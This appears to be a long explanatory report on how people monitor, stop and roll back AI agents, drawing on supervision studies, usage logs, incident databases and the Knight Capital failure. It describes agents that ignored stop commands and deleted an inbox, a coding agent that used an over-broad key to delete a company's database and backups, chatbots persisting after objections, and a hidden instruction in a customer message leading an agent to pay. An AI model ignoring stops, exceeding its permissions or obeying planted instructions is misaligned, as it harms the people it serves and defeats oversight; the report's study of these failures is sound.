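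Some designs restore the agent and its surroundings together. *AgentRewind* (2026) does this and lets the agent keep information from the failed attempt so that it can try something else. But *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that such information can become false. For example, if the shop has restored a claim's record to "open" but the agent's notes still list the claim as settled, the agent may skip a customer who is still waiting for money.

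### Good work that a rollback destroys

Suppose the manager learns at 2 p.m. that 43 refunds since noon were wrong, and restores the noon copy of the order database. At six refunds a minute, this erases the records of all 720 refunds made since noon. The 677 customers whose refunds were correct still have their money, but the database lists their claims as unpaid. She can rebuild those records from the payment provider's list. Correcting only the 43 wrong entries in the current database would be better, but she would need to know which ones they are.

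Rolling back a group of agents can be even more wasteful. Zhan and colleagues found that the built-in controls of two common frameworks either contained at most a third of faults or saved at most 16% of the work from being redone.

An agent's action is also harder to undo if other people have made changes since. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then changed the file again, as a colleague might. Restoring the version saved before the agent's edit erased the later change in all eight tests. A program that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs, and left the file for a person to sort out when both changes were to the same line.

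Similar damage occurred in other systems. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, the undo command removed a colleague's later change and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so the undo would have passed a check against the original.

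These tests show why an operator should try out an undo before relying on it, but they were small and artificial, and nobody made changes at the same moment, so they don't show how often such losses happen. Results varied even for reopening a closed browser tab, which restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and didn't restore text in a more elaborate editor in any of the three.

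### Rolling back the model

Operators also use "rollback" to mean replacing a new version of a model with the previous one, as OpenAI did with a ChatGPT update in 2025. This changes what the agent will do next but doesn't reverse what it has already done. If a shop's refund agent began to pay bad claims after an upgrade, restoring the old model may stop the bad payments, but the shop still has to recover the money. If the shop only recovers the money, the faulty model stays in place.

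The shop can go back to the old model only if that version is still available, which depends on the provider if the shop rents its model. If the shop also changed the agent's instructions or tools to suit the new model, it would have to restore those too or run an untested combination.

### When the cause matters

To reverse an action, the manager needs to know what the agent did and what the correct state is, but usually not why the agent did it. She can find the 43 wrongful refunds by comparing payments with warehouse scans, then charge them back and correct the records. She has to halt the agent first and account for any payments still being processed, or her list of refunds will be out of date before she finishes.

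The cause matters when she can't tell good actions from bad ones by their results, or doesn't know when the trouble started. If a fault began weeks ago, last night's backup already contains its effects. She can restore an older copy, but the shop loses another day of good records for each day further back she goes.

Restarting is also riskier while the cause is unknown, because a restore can bring the cause back. For example, if a customer's message contained a hidden instruction to pay him, and the shop restores the message queue along with everything else, the agent may read the message and pay him again. If the problem instead came from a warehouse scanner that staff have since repaired, the agent can safely resume.

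Knowing part of the cause is sometimes enough. If the bad payments began with Monday's upgrade and stop when the shop returns to the old model, the manager can keep the agent running on that model without knowing what was wrong with the new one. If she can't narrow the cause down that far, she can give the 43 claims and any similar ones to a clerk instead of the agent.

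## Studies of people supervising agents

A stop button helps the refund manager only if she notices trouble and decides to press it. Researchers have begun to study both steps with people who supervise AI agents. Their experiments are small, with 12 to 36 people each, and most test how well people check an agent's finished work, not whether they stop the agent in time.

### When people step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using an agent that operates a web browser. Each person did 20 tasks, half from a standard set and half of their own choosing, and could pause the agent, take over and hand back control. On average, people carried out 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves on the standard tasks and 0.9 of 7.0 on the tasks they chose.

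People supervising the agent gave three main reasons for stepping in. Sometimes the agent had made a mistake or was repeating the same useless action. Sometimes it had gone against a preference, often one the person hadn't thought to mention, such as a brand of toothpaste. Sometimes the web page was too hard for it to use, for instance because of a drop-down menu. A few people also stopped the agent before anything had gone wrong, especially if they feared a mistake they couldn't undo.

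None of these reasons requires much insight into the agent. A shopper can see the wrong toothpaste in the basket without knowing why the agent chose it. But the recordings contain only the moments when people intervened, so they don't show how many errors people missed.

People also used the same controls very differently. Huq and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups. "Hands-off" users almost never intervened, and "takeover" users stepped in late and then finished the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and took turns with the agent, while "collaborative" users made short corrections early and handed control back. The study had only twenty participants, so there may be other styles, but the results suggest that two managers of the same shop may use the stop button differently.

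Professionals may watch even less than these volunteers did. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers in the summer of 2025. Most of them rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, and reviewed the result afterwards. Those who noticed trouble during a run often relied on rough cues, such as the run taking unusually long.

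Some of the developers also found that correcting an agent mid-run was unreliable. One said he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again. This is sensible for code that isn't in use yet, since the developer can throw the failed attempt away, but the refund agent's failed attempt would include payments.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, and all 17 described their own habits. The interviews are good evidence of how some expert users work, but they don't show how many errors those users miss.

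### Predicting when a person will step in

If a program could predict when the manager would want to intervene, the agent could ask her at those moments and otherwise leave her alone. Huq and colleagues used their recordings to train models to do this. At each step, the model received the history of the run, the current web page and the agent's proposed action, and predicted whether the user would intervene.

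They report that training raised the two models' accuracy by 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points. The larger model, which was also the more accurate, rose from 23.9% to 85.3%. But people intervened at only about one step in seven, so a program that always predicts "no intervention" is also right 85.3% of the time.

The trained model was still more useful than that program, which never asks questions. Its published scores imply that it would have asked roughly 16 questions, about half of them at steps where people intervened and the rest unnecessary. It would have missed about 29 of the 37 interventions in the test. The test also left out the hands-off users, who gave the model no interventions to predict.

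Huq and colleagues then built such models into a working agent. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 participants had rated the ordinary version. Four people were in both groups, and participants were not randomly assigned to a version. The ratings covered qualities such as effort, speed and sense of control, but did not measure whether users prevented more errors.

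A model of this kind also learns when people actually intervene, which may differ from when they should, so it will not flag any fraud that the shop's staff have always overlooked. The manager could use the model to determine when she gets questions, but she would still need a stop button that works at any time.

### Faults that nothing announces

How well people notice faults depends heavily on whether something draws attention to them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each work with a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In another two, its code had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

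| Agent's code | Automatic checks | Participants recognised the fault | Participants repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (72 tasks) | Passed | No fault to find | Nothing to repair |
| Silent defect (71 tasks) | Passed | 30 tasks (42%), by testing the relevant requirement | 28 tasks (39%), including 2 by other routes |
| Visible failure (71 tasks) | Failed, with a comment | Readily, but with no published rate | No published rate |

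Participants could not submit a task until the checks passed, so they had to act on any visible failure. This makes the missing rates less important. The study also does not report how often people wrongly suspected correct code, which an operator would need to know to estimate how many unnecessary stops her staff will make.

Silent defects went unnoticed even though participants usually checked the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones, but many of these checks could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent had to total each member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the balance would be $50 instead of zero.

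Participants tested something relevant to the task's requirements in 40 cases, and the result could have revealed the defect in 35 of them. They misread the evidence on the screen in five of the 35 and recognised the defect in the other 30. They repaired it in 26 of those 30.

Participants were also usually confident in code that still had the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where it survived. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had repaired it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

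Dissanayake and colleagues hoped body measurements would help identify lapses in attention. Smart glasses tracked where participants looked, and a watch recorded their heart activity and breathing. Neither reliably distinguished people who found a defect from people who missed it. Typing was more informative. Unexpectedly, people who repaired the defect spent more of the task not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who didn't repair it), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. The refund shop therefore can't judge how carefully a supervisor is working from how often she clicks.

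Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the effect is real, the refund manager will be most alert just after an alarm and much less alert after an hour of good refunds.

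The defects were artificial, and some were far harder than others. Nine of 12 participants repaired the refund error, but only one of 12 repaired a fault that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The overall 39% is therefore specific to these six defects and may not match the rate at which people catch agents' errors in general.

### A clearer display and misplaced confidence

A better display could help people look in the right place. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly after searching the web. They saw only finished runs, so they never had to decide whether to stop one.

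The ordinary display showed the agent's answer, a log of its steps and screenshots of the pages it had visited. The new display added a list of the requirements the answer had to meet, each with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as which breed of dog the user meant. Clicking an item brought up the relevant part of the log. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

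Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report a Hedges' g of −0.65 for this difference. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages (here 41 seconds) divided by the typical spread of individual results (about 62 seconds), with a small correction for small samples. If the times followed bell curves, a randomly chosen result from the new display would be faster than one from the old display about 68% of the time.

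But participants didn't find more errors with the new display. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the old one because they accepted two more good answers.

People who missed an error were also more confident in the wrong answer when they used the new display. Their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old display (g = 0.85, conventionally a large effect). The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the lists by hand but followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a tick beside it.

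Both effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes no saving. The interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, or from almost no effect to a very large one. The participants all had some experience with agents, and they could search the web and redo a task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Busy staff checking refunds probably wouldn't take those extra steps.

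Overconfidence does more damage when stopping is expensive. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the refund agent is misbehaving, but the manager thinks the chance is 20%. On a quiet day, the threshold for stopping the agent is about 2%, so she will still stop it. In the week before Christmas, the threshold is 44% or more, so she will wrongly let it run.

### Every step, a summary or the result

Supervisors who can see every step still miss errors. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people ran three web tasks at once. They had a complete log, screenshots and a live view of the browser, and could take over at any time. One task was to compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family's visits to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed,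 but none of them arrived at the right answer.

Many participants found the log too long and repetitive to follow. Those who noticed something odd didn't always act on it. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

The same researchers then tried three kinds of summary, again with 12 people, most of whom had taken part in the first study.

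| Summary | What it contained | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 of 23 | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | The answer, with links to the evidence for it | 12 of 23 | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | Requirements for the answer, and the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 | 9.0 minutes |

People did worst with the summary that focused on the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained their decision by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable. But an agent can carry out one step of a reasonable plan badly, and a flowchart of the plan doesn't show that mistake. Some participants felt lost with the specification, though, and opened the full log more often than with the other two.

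This comparison is only suggestive, because each summary came with different questions, everyone had access to the full log, and a gap of 15 to 9 could be due to chance. None of these studies ran the best test of whether operators can stop following each decision, which would be to randomly assign some supervisors to see every step and others to see only the result.

Instead of reading everything, many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the agent's plan as a fair account of what it had done, skimmed its summaries, or took passing tests as proof that its code was correct. The programming experiment shows how relying on tests can fail, since every silent defect had passed the checks.

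Some developers also trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One accepted its use of an unfamiliar software library because he had no way to judge it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for independent evidence. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This is a reasonable precaution, but agents trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

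Checking only the result has a different weakness, because a faulty method can still give an acceptable answer. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analysis. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and would have passed a check of the output.

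The shortcut would give a wrong answer for the next group whose most-recorded fly was unusual. Anyone who will run the agent every day should therefore care how it got its answer, though someone who wants only one number today may not. Similarly, the refund shop's hourly total can look right even when the agent pays some customers it shouldn't and refuses some honest ones, so the shop also has to match individual payments to parcels.

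### Before, during and after a run

Passi and Singh compare three ways for researchers in the laboratory to supervise an agent: steering it before a run, monitoring it during the run and auditing its work afterwards.

| Method | Example from the laboratory | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Deciding how much of the scientific method to put in the instructions | Someone has to foresee what could go wrong |
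| Live monitoring | Checking on a graph that a walking fly's left and right legs alternate | A person may not keep up with the agent |
| Auditing afterwards | Finding that one fly had stood in for the group | The harm may already have happened |

Auditing can take a lot of reading. In one example Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A supervisor would need about half an hour to read them. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but they warn that its explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

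For live monitoring, they recommend a few well-chosen cues instead of a scrolling log. For example, a scientist can see at a glance if the two lines on the graph of leg movements stop alternating. But the graph can still look plausible when there is a subtler fault. One programming language the laboratory uses numbers video frames from zero and another numbers them from one, so an agent that overlooks this attaches every label to the neighbouring frame.

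Steering avoids the need to react quickly, though the laboratory's researchers disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, which left it to choose more of the method itself. But the researchers worried that by writing very detailed instructions, they had done the hard part of the task for it. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds has less reason to worry about this, since it wants correct refunds and isn't testing what the agent can work out by itself.

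Passi and Singh conclude, as Wiener does, that a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it. Their cases support this conclusion for faults that look like success. The cases are weaker evidence about stopping an agent during a run, because the laboratory's team mostly examined runs after they finished. Passi also worked on the interviews with developers, so the two studies are not fully independent.

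### Whether supervising erodes the skill to intervene

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). According to Dissanayake and colleagues, she argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need to intervene when the automation fails. Lin and colleagues' case for a minimum level of understanding depends on a similar loss of skill.

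The argument holds only if intervening requires skill and supervising erodes that skill. The programming experiment supports the first condition. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they had rated their own ability, but the pattern is what one would expect.

None of these studies tests the second part, because none followed the same people over time. In preliminary interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant said that her coding had become "rusty" since she began to generate everything with AI, but nobody measured her skill before or after. In their experiment, people who often used agents found about as many defects as people who seldom did. This gives no sign of rapid skill loss, although frequent users may have been more skilled to begin with.

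The developers in the interview study described a loss that is easier to observe. They knew less about code an agent had written than about code they had written themselves, and one spent a long time changing a font size. This unfamiliarity with a particular piece of work can appear on the first day, and a developer may have it without having lost any general ability to program.

Researchers could test Bainbridge's claim by assigning some refund clerks to supervise an agent while others keep processing claims by hand. Both groups would be given the same faulty refunds at the start and again after six months. If only the supervisors became worse at finding and correcting the faults, supervising would be the likely cause. The shop could run a small version of this test on the days when it switches the agent off for practice.

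## What usage logs and incident collections show

Usage logs and incident databases come closer than experiments with a few dozen supervisors to showing how people treat an agent that works for them every day. Companies that sell agents log how customers supervise them. These logs cover a vast number of ordinary runs but seldom show whether an intervention was right. Public databases collect reports of what went wrong when AI systems caused harm, so they leave out most problems that someone stopped in time.

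### From approving each step to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent while it works.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
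| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

The users who approve more actions automatically also interrupt more. Anthropic explains both changes as a shift in how people supervise. A user who reviews each action before it runs can correct the agent by refusing one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she lets it run, interrupting becomes her main way to correct it. The refund manager would make the same shift if she removed the approval gate for refunds above $200 and watched the payment log instead.

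Other explanations also fit the figures. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some may be changing a default setting they dislike. The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The figures, published in mid-February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

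The two averages also don't show that the same people approve automatically and interrupt. The averages would look the same if users who still approved each step did all the extra interrupting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small. It is only four percentage points, although the rate nearly doubled. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions instead fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

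### Whether the interruptions were right

Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude, its own model, sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had the help they needed (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about the task (5%). Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the sessions to check these labels.

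Like Huq and colleagues' recordings, these logs don't show which faults people missed. The 9% of turns that experienced users interrupted could include every turn in which the agent was about to do damage, or none. The logs also count an interruption the same way whether it came before or after the agent deleted a file. Researchers could check a random sample of uninterrupted turns for missed faults and record what the agent had already done when each interruption came.

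Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Stopping to ask helps only if the agent tends to be uncertain when it is likely to make a mistake, and Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask at the wrong moments.

The log data on reversibility are more encouraging for programmers than for the refund shop. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where people can usually test work before anyone depends on it. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and the refund agent sends one in every five calls, which is 25 times the 0.8% rate in the sample.

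In the same sample, 73% of calls appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where approving every step takes longest. These are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### Newer figures on approval

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic takes this as a sign that approval becomes a habit, though it grants that most requests probably concern safe commands. The approval rate alone can't show whether users are being careless, because if 99% of requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them.

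Anthropic's test with dangerous commands gives better evidence. According to the software vendor Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (14%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue". Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single requests, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

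These results are strong evidence against relying on a person to approve hundreds of small actions. They are weaker evidence for the classifier, since Anthropic sells the product it tested, and the classifier's false alarm rate also matters.

Anthropic has since made automated checking the default on several of its plans, which makes later figures hard to compare with those from February. A classifier may now check each action in a session without manual approval, so a further rise in such sessions wouldn't necessarily mean less oversight.

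Long runs may get the least human attention. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a software vendor's research group, jellyfishresearch, reports low supervision in more than 80% of long-running turns. Like Anthropic's logs, this figure measures how much people were involved, not how many faults they missed.

### How often something stopped a harmful system

Perez looked for stops in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on 1,400 incidents and answered three questions about each:

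- Was the AI system central to the harm?
- What, if anything, stopped the system?
- Could anything have stopped it, and if the means didn't exist, was legal authority or technology missing?

Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these (80%). The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
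| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop inside the system, in real time | 32 |

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day when it began producing racist messages. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Built-in technical stops, the closest thing to a kill switch, were the rarest way of stopping a system.

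A stop that works well often leaves nothing to report, so the 80% does not measure how often stop buttons fail. Suppose refund agents at many shops misbehave 1,000 times in a year. Staff quietly stop 900 of these cases, and the other 100 reach the news, including 20 that someone eventually stopped. A researcher who counted news reports would find that people stopped 20% of the cases, but they actually stopped 92%. Perez notes that the database also accepts near misses, which reduces this bias, but nobody knows how many it contains. The database also over-represents recent and highly visible harms, such as faked videos.

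The definition of a stop also matters. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete, so a shopping mall that withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a child falls under "no stop". Yet Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian. The distinction is defensible if the tests were a continuing danger, but one could argue that the robots were too.

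### How far the two models agreed

| Question | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Could anything have stopped it? | 60% | 0.32 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because most incidents had no stop, two coders who guessed "no stop" most of the time would often agree. A kappa of 0.46 with 80% agreement implies about 63% agreement by chance alone. Perez notes that kappa tends to understate agreement when one answer is this common.

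He settled some disagreements by his own judgement, some by fixed rules, and the rest by choosing whichever answer was worse for his argument. Choosing the opposite answers would raise the share of incidents without a stop from 80% to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share was 83%. The main result therefore doesn't depend much on how he settled the disagreements.

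The coding could still be wrong where the models agreed, since they may have made the same mistake. Perez reread 24 incidents the models had agreed on and changed the coding of five. He had picked difficult cases, so the error rate across the whole collection is probably lower than one in five. Having people code a random sample would give a usable estimate of that rate.

### Whether authority or technology was missing

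In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but lacked something, which Perez classed as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. An example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics documented its errors for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

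The split between missing authority and technical problems depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez instructed the models to attribute harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as faked videos, to a lack of authority. He reasoned that the main problem for victims was the lack of a legal duty to remove the content and of a remedy that works across borders. But platforms also can't reliably screen out such content in advance, which is a technical problem. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the share due to missing authority would fall from 80% to 41%.

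For systems that act over several steps with little supervision, the balance is already reversed, with authority missing in 5 cases and technology in 30. Only 6 of those 30 cases involved software agents, which is too few to guide a refund shop's decision about building better stop mechanisms. Another 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots.

These more autonomous systems were stopped in 32% of their 120 incidents, compared with 18% for the least autonomous systems. Perez says the evidence can't show whether this is because institutions are more wary of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. The models' answers also matched less often on a system's autonomy than on what had stopped it.

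### Failed stops and missing repairs

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 publicly reported incidents in which something went wrong between agents and people, and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. They took the incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. An incident may involve one user or thousands, and it can fall under several kinds of failure.

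Many of the cases involve chatbots because the term "agent" is used broadly. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents, meaning that a person took part in each of the system's contributions. The system took the lead in the other 242. Four of the 12 kinds concern what happened after an error.

| Failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
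| People could see the problem but had no time to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Those affected could not undo or remedy the harm | 22 | 20 | 42 |

An agent built on the program OpenClaw began bulk-deleting the Gmail inbox of a director of alignment at Meta, whose job concerns making AI systems do what people intend. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept deleting emails. It had irreversibly deleted more than 200 by the time she got to her computer and ended the process there.

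Of the 42 failed stops, 25 were low-autonomy cases, and most of those involved a chatbot that continued after the user objected rather than an agent that ignored an off switch. For example, users of the companion chatbot Replika reported that it kept making sexual advances after they rejected them. The other 17 were high-autonomy cases, which are closer to the refund manager's problem.

Lack of time was mostly a problem at high autonomy. A coding agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent used a key that was meant for managing web addresses but also allowed it to delete data. A key with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. A stop like the refund shop's, which takes ten seconds to reach every part of its system, would have been too late even if someone had pressed the button at once.

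Repairs can also fail because the harm is to an outsider. While testing what it could do with a gym's booking system, an agent removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it said it couldn't restore the person's place.

Wang and colleagues coded the incidents themselves. Two of them separately coded a sample of 139, and their kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 depending on the type of failure. That is much higher than for Perez's models, but it doesn't show that people are better at this work than language models, because the two coders had helped write the definitions over more than 16 rounds of revision and were answering different questions from the models.

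Their search also missed many relevant incidents. They checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that it missed about 230. They warn against treating their counts as rates. They also warn against attributing every difference to autonomy, since most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent.

### Where the two collections meet

Both collections draw on the AI Incident Database, so they are more useful for filling each other's gaps than for confirming each other's findings. Perez counts 340 incidents in which nobody used an available stop, but he doesn't separate operators who noticed nothing from those who knew about the harm and carried on. Wang and colleagues count unnoticed errors, and found more than three times as many as failed stops. This supports the view that detection deserves at least as much attention as the stop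 button, although both counts depend on what people reported.

The collections seem to disagree about resistance because they define it differently. Perez looked for systems that acted against an attempt to interrupt them and found only two, one of them a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer. Wang and colleagues count any attempt that didn't restore human control, which would include one that failed because of a broken connection between a phone and an agent. This broader kind appears to be more common.

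Both collections suggest that autonomous systems are harder to stop. In Perez's cases, these systems more often lacked a technical means of stopping, and in those of Wang and colleagues, they more often left people no time to act. Perez has no category for harm that nobody could undo, so only the 42 cases of missing repair provide evidence about rollback. They can't be used to estimate how often rollback succeeded, because a company that restores its database within an hour has little reason to tell a journalist.

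Wang and colleagues note that neither repository records how many actions an agent took after the last human input, whether it had to pass an approval gate, or whether anyone could reverse the outcome. The refund shop could log all three for its agent. If it also logged whether each stop turned out to be justified and how many payments had gone out by then, it would soon know more about its own stop button than it could learn from either repository.

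## Five cases of stopping or rolling back an automated system

Incident databases list what stopped a system but seldom record what people knew when they decided to stop it. For five cases, companies, a regulator or users have published enough to show what signal appeared, who noticed it, what they understood, how long the stop took and what they could undo. Three of the cases involve AI agents. The other two involve Knight Capital's trading router, which was conventional software, and the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, which was a chatbot. In both of these, people had to respond to a fault before they understood it.

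### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router sent large numbers of unintended orders to the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

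The router split each customer's order, the "parent", into smaller "child" orders and sent these to trading venues. Knight stopped using one of its routines, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, engineers moved the function that signaled to Power Peg that a parent order was complete, and nobody retested the routine. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, where the setting still started Power Peg. The routine kept sending child orders because it could no longer detect that a parent order was complete.

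The first signal came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The emails were far more informative than a typical anomaly alarm because they named the routine at fault. But Knight had not designed them as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

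When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account collected such trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares came from. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, fell behind in heavy trading and did not show the account's $2 million limit.

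Nothing connected that limit to the router. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it bought and shares it sold without owning them. If these built up at a steady rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within the first second. Such a stop would have been practical only if the account rarely passed $2 million on ordinary days, and the SEC did not report how often it did. But Knight had the necessary technology, because one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

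Instead, technical staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so incoming orders now started it there too. The rollback made the failure worse because staff had misread which part had failed, though the newest change is often a sensible suspect.

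In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million on the resulting positions, or about $10 million a minute. The trades also moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

Staff could have justified disconnecting the router without a diagnosis. Suppose disconnecting it would have cost Knight $5 million in lost business. Ten minutes after the market opened, Knight stood to lose about $360 million over another 35 minutes of trading, so under the refund manager's rule, disconnecting would have been the better choice if the chance of a serious fault was above about 1.4%. Staff could not have known the eventual loss, but they could see that something was badly wrong. They had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on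 when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The SEC also noted that Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, similar to the refund shop's comparison of refunds with parcels. Such a check would have exposed the fault even if nobody remembered what Power Peg was.

Knight had an earlier, more general warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 failure. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

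### ChatGPT's flattering update

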